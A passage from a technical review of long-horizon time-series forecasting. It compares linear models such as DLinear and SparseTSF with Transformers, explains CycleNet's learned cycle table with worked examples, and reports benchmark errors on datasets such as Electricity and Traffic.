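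|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 96 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.201 |
| Electricity | 720 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.246 | 0.254 |
| Traffic | 96 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.613 |
| Traffic | 720 | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.464 | 0.626 | 0.660 |
| Weather | 96 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.217 | 0.266 |
| Weather | 720 | 0.326 | 0.323 | 0.338 | 0.403 | 0.419 |
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.449 |
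| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.624 | 0.472 | 0.440 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| ETTh2 | 720 | 0.698 | 0.605 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.515 |

On Electricity and Traffic, all three linear models beat both Transformers by a wide margin. On ETTh1 and ETTh2 the result depends on the variant, and DLinear does worse than FEDformer on ETTh2 at 720 steps. The linear models were also much smaller and faster. With a window of 96 steps and a horizon of 720, DLinear has about 140,000 parameters and takes 0.4 milliseconds per forecast, against 14.9 million parameters and 164 milliseconds for Autoformer.

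In this comparison, however, the linear models received 336 steps of input and the Transformers 96. With 96 steps for every model, the results that Lin and colleagues compiled, averaged over the four horizons, are much closer. DLinear scores 0.212 on Electricity and 0.625 on Traffic, while FEDformer scores 0.214 and 0.610. DLinear is better on Weather (0.265 against 0.309) and clearly worse on ETTh2 (0.559 against 0.437). Much of the linear models' lead therefore came from the longer window, which covers two weeks of hourly data.

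Zeng and colleagues used unequal input windows because, when they varied the window length, the linear models improved with more input on most datasets, while the Transformers stayed level or got worse. It is fair to conclude that a linear layer, unlike the Transformers of 2021 and 2022, could make use of two weeks of history.

In another experiment, they forecast the same 720 hours of Electricity from two input windows, one directly before the forecast period and one 96 hours earlier. The older input raised FEDformer's error only from 0.251 to 0.265 and Autoformer's from 0.255 to 0.287. At that range, the models evidently relied on patterns that were much the same four days earlier. Shuffling the readings inside each window raised the average error on ETTh1 by 81% for the linear layer, 73% for FEDformer and 57% for Autoformer. On exchange rates, shuffling raised the linear layer's error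 by 27% but had practically no effect on the Transformers. The Transformers used the order of the readings on periodic data, but apparently not on the exchange rates.

### Why DLinear's two layers amount to one

Linear and DLinear have identical errors on Electricity and Traffic in the table above. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) explains why the decomposition adds so little.

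A moving average is a linear map, since each trend value is a weighted sum of readings. It can therefore be written as a matrix D, so that the trend is Dx and the seasonal part x − Dx. If B and C are the weights of the two layers and c and d their constant terms, DLinear's forecast is

x̂ = B(x − Dx) + C(Dx) + c + d = (B − BD + CD)x + (c + d)

The expression in brackets is a single matrix, so every DLinear model is a plain linear model. Conversely, setting B = C = A reproduces any linear model with matrix A, because the two terms containing D cancel.

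A window of three readings and a moving average over three steps make a small example. Padding repeats the first and last readings once, which gives

D = 1/3 × [2 1 0; 1 1 1; 0 1 2]

with semicolons between the rows. For the readings 3, 6, 9 the trend is 4, 6, 8 and the seasonal part −1, 0, 1. Suppose the seasonal layer copies the first seasonal value, B = (1, 0, 0), and the trend layer copies the last trend value, C = (0, 0, 1). The forecast is −1 + 8 = 7. The combined weights B − BD + CD are (1/3, 0, 2/3), and 3/3 + 0 + 18/3 is also 7.

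Instance normalisation barely changes the picture. For one future step with weights a₁ to a_L and constant b, a linear layer with normalisation gives

x̂ = μ + σ·(Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/σ + b) = Σ aᵢxᵢ + (1 − Σ aᵢ)·μ + σb

The division and multiplication by σ cancel everywhere except in the constant term. Since μ is the average of the readings, the total weight on reading i is aᵢ + (1 − Σ aᵢ)/L, and these weights always add up to 1. In practice this means that if every reading in the window rises by 5, the forecast rises by 5. An unconstrained linear layer can learn this property, but normalisation enforces it. Toner and Darlow sort the linear forecasters accordingly:

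| Models | Forecast | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, DLinear, FITS | Ax + b | None |
| NLinear | Ax + b | Each row of A adds up to 1 |
| RLinear; DLinear or FITS with normalisation | Ax + σ(x)·b | Each row of A adds up to 1 |

RLinear is a linear layer with RevIN. FITS applies its linear layer to Fourier coefficients. Its place in the table is based on the assumptions that it keeps all frequencies and that the window is at most two steps shorter than the horizon.

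Under a squared-error loss, fitting any of these models is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and models with the same form should converge to the same solution on the same data. Ordinary least squares computes that solution directly. Toner and Darlow trained four normalised variants on ETTh1 for 50 epochs and found nearly identical weight matrices. Across eight datasets and four horizons, the least-squares solutions were better in 23 of 32 settings, though mostly by tiny margins. On Traffic at 720 hours, for example, the scores without normalisation were 0.450 for least squares, 0.450 for DLinear and 0.451 for the linear layer.

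Models with the same form can still differ after training, because training usually stops before full convergence. This probably explains the gap between the errors of Linear and DLinear on ETTh1 at 720 hours in the table from Zeng and colleagues (0.624 against 0.472). In Toner and Darlow's runs, which used a longer window, the errors were 0.512 and 0.522. Normalisation can have a much larger effect, and on ETTh2 at 720 hours it reduced the least-squares error from 0.900 to 0.380.

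A linear layer can also find cycles without any decomposition. When Zeng and colleagues plotted DLinear's weights for the Traffic dataset, the most recent input reading had high weights for forecasts a whole number of days ahead. Its weights were highest at 168, 336, 504 and 672 hours, which are whole weeks.

The algebra does not extend to nonlinear models. If the seasonal part and the trend pass through separate nonlinear networks, the sum of the outputs no longer reduces to one matrix, and Autoformer's attention weights also depend on the input. Decomposition still gives such a network no new information, because the trend is a function of the same readings, and a large enough network could compute the moving average in its first layer. Decomposition may make a good solution easier to learn, but this has to be tested by experiment. Lin and colleagues later ran an experiment comparing four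 decomposition methods. The argument also does not show that linear models are good enough, and Toner and Darlow themselves suggest that a linear model may have too little capacity for the larger datasets.

### SparseTSF

*SparseTSF* (2024), which shares three of its authors with CycleNet, went further in the direction of simplicity. It forecasts each phase of the cycle as a short series of its own. For hourly data with a 30-day window and a 30-day horizon, it works as follows:

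1. Subtract the window's mean.
2. Add to each reading a weighted sum of the 25 readings centred on it, using learned weights. Otherwise the forecast for 6 p.m. would ignore what happened at 5 and 7 p.m.
3. Fold the window by the 24-hour cycle, which gives 24 short series of 30 values each, such as all the readings for 6 p.m.
4. Use one linear layer to turn the 30 past values of each short series into 30 future values. All 24 phases share this layer.
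5. Put the forecasts back in time order and add the mean.

With cycle length W, the number of parameters is

(L/W)·(H/W) + 2⌊W/2⌋ + 1

which here is 30 × 30 + 25 = 925. An ordinary linear layer for the same task has 519,120. With a 96-hour window and horizon the count is 4 × 4 + 25 = 41. If a pattern repeats exactly, each short series is constant, and the shared layer only has to forecast the trend. The seasonal naive forecast is a special case, in which the layer copies the last of the 30 values into every future day.

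SparseTSF is also linear once the mean has been subtracted, but it can represent only a small subset of linear models, so Toner and Darlow's equivalence does not apply to it. Ait Yahia and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction by fitting both kinds of model directly by regularised least squares, leaving out step 2 and using a window of 720 steps.

| Dataset | Horizon | One layer shared by all phases (parameters) | Full linear layer |
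|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.426 (900) | 0.434 |
| Electricity | 96 | 0.140 (120) | 0.133 |
| Electricity | 720 | 0.206 (900) | 0.203 |
| Traffic | 720 | 0.451 (900) | 0.449 |
| ETTm2 | 96 | 0.198 (30) | 0.162 |
| Weather | 96 | 0.214 (30) | 0.168 |

On hourly data the restriction reduces accuracy only slightly, and on ETTh1 it improves it, presumably because a model with 900 parameters has less room to fit noise. On the 10- and 15-minute data it reduces accuracy a lot at short horizons, where the readings just before the forecast matter most. A model that folds by 48 steps, as in those two rows (12 hours on ETTm2 and 8 on Weather), uses only one reading in every 48 for each future value. SparseTSF's own experiments use a cycle length of 4 on the ETTm and Weather datasets. Four steps are an hour or less, so the folding there reduces the number of weights and is unrelated to the daily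 cycle. On ETTh1 the true length of 24 did work best, but the differences are small, with average errors of 0.405, 0.400, 0.394 and 0.402 for lengths of 6, 12, 24 and 48.

### Long cycles and distorted edges

No model can separate a cycle that is longer than its window using the window's readings alone. The business from the first section uses 10 units on each weekday and 4 on each weekend day. A four-day window contains 10, 10, 10, 10 whether it ends on Thursday night or Friday night, but the next value is 10 on Friday and 4 on Saturday. A model that receives only these readings must give the same forecast both times, however many layers it has. The forecast that minimises squared error is 7, which is wrong by 3 on both days. Real weekdays differ slightly from one another, so a model can sometimes identify the day from real readings, but not reliably.

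SparseTSF's own results show how much this matters. The errors below are averages over several horizons.

| Look-back window | ETTh1 (daily cycle) | Electricity (daily and weekly) | Traffic (daily and weekly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 0.428 | 0.222 | 0.635 |
| 192 hours | 0.413 | 0.183 | 0.467 |
| 336 hours | 0.404 | 0.171 | 0.429 |
| 720 hours | 0.394 | 0.163 | 0.405 |

When the input window grows from 96 to 192 hours, it becomes longer than a week, and SparseTSF's error falls by 26% on Traffic and 18% on Electricity. The error falls by only 4% on ETTh1, which has no comparable weekly cycle. SparseTSF folds by 24 hours throughout, so it learns the weekly pattern through the weights it gives to different days. For example, it can give a high weight to the reading seven days before the one it forecasts, which a 96-hour window does not include.

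Autoformer and FEDformer partly avoid this problem because they also receive timestamps. When Zeng and colleagues removed the timestamps, error on Traffic at 336 hours rose from 0.676 to 0.908 for Autoformer, but only from 0.627 to 0.650 for FEDformer. Timestamps can identify tomorrow as a Saturday, but the model still has to learn from training what a Saturday looks like for each channel.

Padding causes a different problem at the edges of the window. According to *EMForecaster* (2025), DLinear extends the window with copies of its first and last values. With a 25-step average, the last trend value is the mean of 12 earlier readings and 13 copies of the last reading, which therefore has 52% of the weight. If a customer uses 200 units an hour for twelve hours of the day and 100 for the other twelve, the true level is 150, and the trend stays between 148 and 152 in the middle of the window.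 But the last trend value is (24 × 200 + 100)/25 = 196 if the window ends after the last high-use hour, and 104 if it ends twelve hours later. In both cases, most of the cycle has moved into the trend at the point where the forecast begins.

The algebra shows that DLinear's two layers can undo this distortion, so it does not limit what the model can represent. However, it makes the "trend" and "seasonal" parts misleading as descriptions of the data. In a nonlinear model such as Autoformer, which repeats the split in every layer, later layers are not guaranteed to correct the distortion. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) adds that the moving average is not learnable, so a model cannot adjust it to suit the data.

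### The models that replaced them

Transformers became competitive again soon after 2022, with different inputs to the attention mechanism. PatchTST (2023) applies attention to short segments of the window, and iTransformer (2024) applies it between channels. With a 96-step window, Lin and colleagues report average errors on Traffic of 0.481 for PatchTST and 0.428 for iTransformer, against 0.610 for FEDformer, 0.620 for TimesNet and 0.625 for DLinear. The result of Zeng and colleagues therefore holds only for the Transformers of its time.

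TimeBase (2025) and PhaseFormer (2026) keep SparseTSF's folding. TimeBase passes the values at each phase through two small linear layers and has 396 parameters, compared with 925 for SparseTSF. PhaseFormer uses attention to exchange information between phases. With 720 steps of input, its average error on Traffic is 0.386, compared with 0.413 for SparseTSF and 0.394 for PatchTST. Ait Yahia and colleagues attribute SparseTSF's higher error on Traffic to its linearity, because sharing one layer across phases raises the error on that dataset by at most 2%.

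CycleNet keeps the linear layer but stores the cycle outside the input window, as a table of trained values, and uses the time index to find the right phase. It can model a weekly cycle with a four-day window because the table can hold a value for every hour of the week.

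## How CycleNet forecasts with a learned cycle

CycleNet has two parts, a backbone and a cycle table Q with one row per phase and one column per channel. For Electricity, the table has 168 rows, one for each hour of the week, and 321 columns. Every window uses the same table. Lin and colleagues initialize the table to zero, so the model starts out as the backbone alone. Gradient descent then adjusts the table and the backbone together to reduce the squared error of the forecasts.

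### The forecast step by step

Let φ be the phase of the first step in the look-back window. The model then makes a forecast as follows:

1. Roll the table so that row φ comes first, and repeat it until it is L steps long. This is the input cycle, c_in(φ).
2. Subtract the input cycle from the window, which leaves the residual.
3. Let the backbone forecast the next H values of the residual.
4. Roll the table to phase (φ + L) mod W, where the forecast starts, and repeat it until it is H steps long. Add this future cycle, c_out(φ), to the forecast residual.

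For example, suppose a single channel has W = 4 and Q = (10, 20, 30, 20), with a window of L = 6 steps that starts at phase φ = 1 and a horizon of H = 3. The forecast starts at phase (1 + 6) mod 4 = 3. For simplicity, the backbone here forecasts the mean of the six residuals, 2, for every future step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
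| Cycle | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Reading | 22 | 31 | 23 | 12 | 21 | 33 | – | – | – |
| Residual | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast | – | – | – | – | – | – | 22 | 12 | 22 |

The paper's formulas describe a window that ends at step t, but they roll the table by t mod W for the input and by (t + L) mod W for the forecast, which is correct only if t is the window's first step. Lin and colleagues' published code instead uses the phase of the first step after the window. This adds the same offset, L, to both rolls, so the forecasts don't change, but the rows of Q get different labels, which anyone who plots the table has to allow for. With L = 96 and W = 168, row 0 holds the value for phase 72. If the data start at midnight on a Monday, phase 72 is midnight at the start of Thursday.

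The code numbers the steps of the whole dataset before splitting it, which keeps the phases aligned between training and test data. This works only if no readings are missing, because one missing hour would shift every later phase by one. For practical use, Lin and colleagues suggest computing the phase from the timestamp. If the timestamps are in universal time, people's habits will still shift by one row relative to the table when the clocks change.

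During training, each entry in the table can affect the forecasts both directly and through the backbone's input. Suppose the true values in the example are 24, 13 and 23, so the forecasts were too low by 2, 1 and 1. Raising the entries for phases 3, 0 and 1 would raise the forecasts directly, but it would also lower the mean residual of the input, which lowers the forecasts. With the backbone held fixed and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on the sum of squared errors changes Q to (10.07, 19.93, 29.73, 20.27). The entry for phase 2 falls, although the forecast doesn't cover that phase, and the entry for phase 1 falls slightly, although its forecast was too low. The sum of squared errors still drops from 6 to 4.6.

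### A linear model whose intercept depends on the phase

CycleNet/Linear, the simpler of the two published versions, uses a single linear layer as its backbone. With weights A and constant terms b, and without instance normalisation, its forecast is

x̂ = A(x − c_in(φ)) + b + c_out(φ) = Ax + (b + c_out(φ) − A·c_in(φ))

The expression in the last brackets does not depend on the readings. For any given phase it is a fixed list of H numbers, so CycleNet/Linear is a linear regression whose intercept depends on the phase. In the example, every entry of A is 1/6 and b is zero, which gives these intercepts:

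| Phase of the window's first step | Forecast step 1 | Forecast step 2 | Forecast step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.67 | 1.67 | −8.33 |
| 1 | −1.67 | −11.67 | −1.67 |
| 2 | −11.67 | −1.67 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 11.67 | 1.67 |

The six readings have a mean of 23.67. Adding the second row gives 22, 12 and 22, as before.

Toner and Darlow showed that DLinear has the form Ax + b, with the same b for every window. Decomposing the window differently cannot make b depend on the phase, because the trend and the seasonal part are both functions of the readings. A nonlinear network that receives only the window has the same limitation. In the earlier example of a four-day window and a business that uses 10 units on weekdays and 4 at weekends, neither kind of model can distinguish Thursday night from Friday night, but CycleNet can. With W = 7 and Q = (10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 4, 4), the residuals are zero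 on both nights. The future cycle starts at phase 4 after the Monday-to-Thursday window and at phase 5 after the Tuesday-to-Friday window, so CycleNet correctly forecasts 10 for Friday and 4 for Saturday.

As Ait Yahia and colleagues point out, the phase is extra information that models do not receive if they forecast each channel separately and do not use timestamps. When CycleNet beats such a model, some of the improvement may come from this extra input, and another way of supplying the phase might have worked just as well.

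If the window is longer than the cycle, a plain linear layer can estimate the phase's usual value from the window's readings, for example by copying the value from a week earlier. The table can still help by averaging out more noise. A 336-hour window contains only two readings for each hour of the week, whereas the Electricity training set contains about 110. If the pattern doesn't drift, forecasting from the mean of two noisy readings gives an expected squared error of 1.5 times the noise variance, compared with 1.01 times for the mean of 110.

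Statisticians have long used regressions with seasonal intercepts. *Structural Periodic Vector Autoregressions* (2024) starts from such a model, which forecasts several economic series from their joint past, and also lets the weights on past values vary with the season where the data support it. Of these series, industrial production had the most periodic structure beyond its seasonal means, and the federal funds rate had none. CycleNet/Linear lets only the intercept vary. It has to use the same weights for an unusually high reading at 6 p.m. as for one at 4 a.m., even if only the 6 p.m. reading tends to persist for hours.

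CycleNet's intercepts are also less flexible than those of a regression with unrestricted intercepts. With 168 phases and a horizon of 720 steps, the unrestricted regression would need 168 × 720 = 120,960 intercepts for each channel, while CycleNet derives them all from the 168 numbers in one column of Q, together with A and b. This reduces the risk of fitting noise but complicates the optimisation. The unrestricted regression has a closed-form least-squares solution. In CycleNet, the intercept contains the product of A and Q, which are both trainable, so the problem is not convex. Toner and Darlow's guarantee that linear models cannot get stuck during training in a local minimum that isn't global therefore doesn't apply.

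### Why normalisation rescales the cycle

CycleNet applies instance normalisation before it subtracts the cycle and reverses it after adding the cycle back. The table therefore holds values on the normalised scale. With a linear backbone the forecast becomes

x̂ = μ + A(x − μ) + σ·(b + c_out(φ) − A·c_in(φ))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the window. The intercept is now proportional to σ. Suppose the table has an entry of 1.2 for 6 p.m. and the backbone forecasts a residual of 0.1. For a customer with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 50, the forecast is 150 + 50 × 1.3 = 215. If the customer's consumption doubles, both statistics double, and the forecast rises to 430 without any change to the table. In terms of the model x(t) = a + b·q(t mod W) + residual from the first section, normalisation estimates the level a and the size b afresh from every window, and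 Q supplies only the shape q.

These estimates are unreliable when the window is shorter than the cycle. Four weekday readings of 10 have a standard deviation of zero. Normalisation then multiplies the intercept by zero, so CycleNet forecasts 10 for Saturday, whatever the table contains. Real hourly readings vary within the day, so σ is not zero, but it depends on which days are in the window. Suppose a business alternates between using 5 and 15 units on weekdays and uses 4 at weekends. A Saturday reading of 4 is −1.2 on the normalised scale after a window of four weekdays, but −0.65 after a window of two weekdays and a weekend. The table has only one entry for that phase, so the backbone has to correct for the difference.

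The problem seems small at short horizons. Lin and colleagues trained CycleNet/Linear on Electricity with and without normalisation. At 96 hours the MSE was 0.142 in both cases, but at 720 hours it was 0.211 with normalisation and 0.199 without.

### The number of parameters

The table adds W × D parameters to the backbone's. For Electricity that is 168 × 321 = 53,928, which matches the 53.9 thousand that Lin and colleagues report. A linear backbone has L·H weights and H constant terms. The other version, CycleNet/MLP, uses a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

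| Dataset and backbone | L | H | Cycle table | Backbone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, linear | 96 | 720 | 53,928 | 69,840 | 123,768 |
| Electricity, MLP | 96 | 720 | 53,928 | 419,024 | 472,952 |
| Traffic, linear | 96 | 720 | 144,816 | 69,840 | 214,656 |
| ETTh1, linear | 720 | 720 | 168 | 519,120 | 519,288 |

Ait Yahia and colleagues, who took the ETTh1 total from the code, conclude that the cycle, not the backbone, is the lightweight part of the model. This is true for ETTh1, which has only seven channels and a daily cycle. On Traffic, which has 862 channels, the cycle table is twice as large as the linear layer. A yearly cycle in hourly data would need 8,760 rows, or 2.8 million entries for Electricity's channels.

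Subtracting and adding the cycle requires no multiplications, but looking up the right rows for each window takes time. On Electricity, CycleNet/Linear took 29.6 seconds per pass through the training data, while DLinear, which has more parameters, took 18.1. In October 2024 an outside contributor rewrote the lookup, which according to Lin and colleagues made it two to three times faster.

### Choosing the cycle length

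The user has to supply W, which should be the length of the longest stable cycle in the data. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of setting it wrongly. The table gives the MSE of CycleNet/Linear with the horizon and look-back window both set to 96 steps.

| Dataset (true length) | W = 168 | W = 144 | W = 96 | W = 24 | No cycle table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (168) | 0.142 (168) | 0.196 (24) | 0.196 (24) | 0.195 (24) | 0.197 |
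| Traffic (168) | 0.480 (168) | 0.617 (24) | 0.617 (24) | 0.618 (24) | 0.645 |
| Solar-Energy (144) | 0.289 (24) | 0.208 (144) | 0.276 (48) | 0.287 (24) | 0.286 |
| ETTm1 (96) | 0.350 (24) | 0.340 (48) | 0.325 (96) | 0.348 (24) | 0.351 |
| ETTh1 (24) | 0.395 (24) | 0.384 (24) | 0.383 (24) | 0.377 (24) | 0.384 |

The number in brackets after each error is the greatest common divisor of W and the true length P, and it explains most of the results. Row r of the table is used for steps r, r + W, r + 2W and so on. Each of these steps is W positions further along the true cycle than the one before, so they eventually reach every position that differs from the first by a multiple of gcd(W, P). The row holds only one number for all these positions, so the table can represent only the part of the pattern that repeats every gcd(W, P) steps.

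On Electricity, the wrong lengths of 24, 96 and 144 each have a greatest common divisor of 24 with the correct length, 168, so they can represent an average day but not the difference between weekdays and weekends. Their errors are nearly the same. On Solar-Energy, W = 96 leaves a pattern that repeats every 48 steps, or eight hours. This describes a solar plant's day poorly, but slightly better than the four-hour pattern left by W = 24 or W = 168, and its error is also lower. ETTm1 shows the same effect with W = 144, which preserves a twelve-hour pattern.

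Lin and colleagues also plotted the table's contents for one Electricity channel after training with different cycle lengths. With W = 168, the table held a full week, with daily peaks and a different weekend pattern. With W = 24, it held one average day, and with W = 96, that same day repeated four times. With W = 23, it was a straight line, consistent with the rule. Because 23 and 168 have no common divisor greater than 1, each row is trained on every hour of the week equally often, so all rows end up with the same average.

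A multiple of the true length can represent the whole pattern, but each row then has fewer repetitions to learn from. ETTh1 has 360 training days, which gives each row 360 repetitions at W = 24 and about 51 at W = 168. The error rises from 0.377 at W = 24 to 0.395 at W = 168, which is 3% worse than using no table. Lin and colleagues conclude from this experiment that even a badly chosen W does no significant harm. That is roughly right, though on ETTh1 the harm is larger than the benefit of the correct length.

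The correct table appears to help more when less of the cycle fits into the window. It reduces the error by 26% to 28% on Electricity, Traffic and Solar-Energy, whose cycles are longer than the 96-step window. The reduction is 7% on ETTm1, where the window covers exactly one cycle, and 2% on ETTh1, where it covers four. The datasets also differ in how regular they are, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the results on Electricity alone support the same conclusion, because a table with the daily pattern barely lowers the error there. The four-day window already contains four daily cycles, and the linear layer can forecast the fifth from them.

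Later models that use a similar phase lookup also depend on W. *CARNet Cycle-Conditioned Core Aggregation and Redistribution for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that both its model and TQNet, the successor to CycleNet, become less accurate on the Electricity dataset when W differs from 168.

### What the table contains after training

Lin and colleagues describe the table as the historical average cycle of the data, and many of their plots fit this description. The entries for a solar plant follow a day of power generation, and those for a road sensor show a week with morning peaks on weekdays. Channels of the same dataset have different patterns, so each has its own column.

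The description is exact only in the special case where the backbone ignores its input (A = 0). The forecast is then b + c_out(φ), and the table that minimises squared error is the mean at each phase, apart from a constant that b can absorb. If the backbone instead copies the reading from one cycle earlier, A·c_in(φ) equals c_out(φ) at every phase, so the two cancel and the table has no effect on the forecast. In general, training puts into Q whatever the backbone cannot predict from the window. Any pattern that the backbone already forecasts perfectly can be added to the table or removed from it without changing the forecasts.

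This would explain several of Lin and colleagues' observations from the plots. The learned pattern became smoother as the look-back window grew, and smoother still with DLinear as the backbone, while changing the horizon had hardly any effect. The pattern differed more with iTransformer, which combines information from several channels. A plot of Q is therefore useful for checking that the model has found a sensible cycle, but the height of a peak in it isn't a reliable measure of the peak's typical size in the data. With instance normalisation, the values in Q aren't in the original units either.

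### Earlier models with an explicit cycle

Lin and colleagues write that they "pioneer the exploration of explicitly modeling this periodicity" in long-term forecasting. ES-RNN, however, had trained seasonal patterns together with a neural network in 2018, and a closer predecessor dates from 2022. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *DEPTS*, describe the periodic part of a series as a sum of waves,

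z(t) = A₀ + Σ Aₖ·cos(2πFₖt + Pₖ)

where the size Aₖ, frequency Fₖ and offset Pₖ of each wave are trainable. The function depends only on time, covers the whole record and has a separate set of waves for each series. The forecasting network has 30 layers. In each one, a small block turns z into two pieces, one to subtract from the input and one to add to the forecast, and a larger block forecasts from what remains of the input. Gradient descent trains the waves and the network together. This is residual cycle forecasting in all but name, with a smooth function in place of the table and with the subtraction spread over many layers.

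Their experiments also provide some of the best evidence for the individual steps. They measured error as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute values, and tested several numbers of waves. The table gives each variant's best result.

| Variant | Electricity | Traffic | California electricity load | European energy production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.139 | 0.107 | 0.020 | 0.179 |
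| Waves fixed before joint training | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.021 | 0.201 |
| Waves start from random values | 0.175 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.209 |
| Waves subtracted from the input, never added back | 0.206 | 0.118 | 0.073 | 0.225 |

Training the waves jointly with the network reduced the error by about 10% on two datasets and by 1% to 2% on the other two. Subtracting the waves without adding them back performed by far the worst. A network that receives only the residual has no information about the current position in the cycle.

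The random start did badly because gradient descent easily gets stuck at a wrong frequency. Fan and colleagues therefore start from a discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. They take the 128 strongest waves in the training data and, working from the largest down, keep those that improve the fit on validation data, up to a set maximum. CycleNet can start from zeros because it has no frequencies to learn, but the user has to know W.

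Waves can represent a cycle with fewer parameters than a table. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) compares the two for a yearly cycle in daily data, where a table with one value per day takes 365 parameters and ten pairs of waves take 20. The waves' periods also need not fit a whole number of times into one shared cycle. For one Electricity customer, the DEPTS model found waves with periods of 23.995 and 23.920 hours. These alternately reinforce and weaken each other about once every 319 days, so their sum is a daily cycle that grows and shrinks roughly with the seasons. CycleNet's table cannot represent this. However, a table can represent a sudden jump at exactly 8 a.m., which takes many terms to represent as a sum of waves.

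Lin and colleagues cite DEPTS and describe it accurately, so their priority claim presumably depends on the term "long-term". With DEPTS, Fan and colleagues forecast 24 steps at a time on most datasets and 48 on one, while CycleNet's horizons extend to 720. Fan and colleagues also described DEPTS as the first deep-learning design to model complicated periodic dependencies and a mixture of periods at the same time.

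A second predecessor, ReCycle (Residual Cyclic Transformer), dates from May 2024, four months before Lin and colleagues announced that NeurIPS had accepted CycleNet. ReCycle calculates smoothed averages of past data and trains a Transformer to forecast the deviations from them. It also compresses the series along its main cycle so that attention has fewer steps to compare. If the network contributes nothing useful, the forecast falls back on the average, as CycleNet's does on its table when the forecast residual is zero. The two projects may well have run in parallel, and the CycleNet paper does not cite ReCycle. Unlike ReCycle, which computes its baseline with a smoothing formula, CycleNet trains its cycle together with the backbone.

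The claim to have pioneered explicit periodic modelling is therefore too broad. CycleNet's narrower but useful contribution is a simple table of values that can be applied before and after almost any forecasting model, is trained with it, and works on the standard long-horizon benchmarks.

### Limits that the developers acknowledge

Lin and colleagues list four situations in which CycleNet may do badly, including when a cycle's length varies over time, as in heart recordings. *Adaptive Oscillatory-State Alignment for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) later tested models with fixed cycles on artificial series with 16 channels and 12,000 steps. Its own model's lead over CycleNet and TQNet was larger when the cycles varied in timing than when they varied in size, and largest when they varied in size, timing and length together.

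CycleNet also uses the same cycle length W for all channels, which is a problem if their cycles have different lengths. Lin and colleagues suggest splitting the dataset by cycle length or training a separate model for each channel. Setting W to a common multiple of the cycle lengths would also work, just as a weekly table can hold a daily pattern. But for cycles of 24 and 25 steps, the smallest common multiple is 600, and each table entry would have far fewer repetitions to learn from.

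Learning a yearly cycle takes far more training data than is usually available. With only one year of data, each entry in the cycle would have a single reading to learn from and could memorise it.

Lin and colleagues use outliers to explain why adding the table to iTransformer lowered the MAE on Traffic but raised the MSE by 0.020 to 0.024. An average Traffic channel has about 24 readings more than six standard deviations from its mean, compared with 1.4 in Electricity, and the largest reading in a channel is typically 9.3 standard deviations away. Such a reading distorts the learned cycle at its phase in every week. This explanation is plausible, but a rough calculation suggests that it is incomplete. In an average over 73 training weeks, an outlier of 9.3 standard deviations shifts the entry for its phase by 0.13, which adds 0.016 to the squared error there. If all 24 outliers were this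 large and fell at different phases, they would affect 24 of the table's 168 rows and raise the average squared error by only about 0.002. The effect could be larger if outliers cluster at the same phases or if a few channels have much more extreme ones.

Lin and colleagues also leave modelling the relationships between channels to future work. With its usual backbones, CycleNet forecasts each channel separately, so it cannot use a traffic jam at one sensor to forecast traffic at the next sensor down the road.

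The CycleNet paper does not mention lasting changes in the shape of the cycle after training. Instance normalisation can correct the level and size of the pattern in each window, but not its shape. If a factory ends its night shift, the learned cycle keeps the old night-time values until someone retrains the model, and the backbone has to forecast the difference as part of the residual.

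## How much the learned cycle improves CycleNet's forecasts

Lin and colleagues tested CycleNet in 2024 on eight datasets: the four ETT sets, Electricity, Traffic, Solar-Energy and Weather. Every model received 96 steps of input and forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead. The researchers trained CycleNet for up to 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged five runs with different random seeds. They took the other models' results from the iTransformer and TimeMixer papers. TimeMixer is a 2024 model that forecasts from versions of the input window at several time resolutions. The table gives the MSE averaged over the four horizons, with the lowest value in each row in bold.

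| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeMixer | iTransformer | CycleNet/Linear | CycleNet/MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.456 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.454 | **0.432** | 0.457 |
| ETTh2 | 0.559 | 0.387 | **0.364** | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.388 |
| ETTm1 | 0.403 | 0.387 | 0.381 | 0.407 | 0.386 | **0.379** |
| ETTm2 | 0.350 | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.288 | 0.272 | **0.266** |
| Electricity | 0.212 | 0.205 | 0.182 | 0.178 | 0.170 | **0.168** |
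| Solar-Energy | 0.330 | 0.270 | 0.216 | 0.233 | 0.235 | **0.210** |
| Traffic | 0.625 | 0.481 | 0.484 | **0.428** | 0.485 | 0.472 |
| Weather | 0.265 | 0.259 | **0.240** | 0.258 | 0.254 | 0.243 |

One version of CycleNet or the other has the lowest error on five datasets. Lin and colleagues describe the results as state of the art everywhere except on Traffic, although TimeMixer has a lower MSE on ETTh2 and Weather. The leads are modest, from 0.5% on ETTm1 to 6% on Electricity. On Solar-Energy the lead is 0.006, and the standard deviation between CycleNet/MLP's runs is 0.005, compared with about 0.001 on most other datasets. Later models have lower errors. *CARNet Cycle-Conditioned Core Aggregation and Redistribution for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* reports 0.158 on Electricity, and with 336 steps of input *Paloma* (2026) averages 0.404 on ETTh1, against 0.415 for CycleNet/Linear.

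### Five backbones with and without the table

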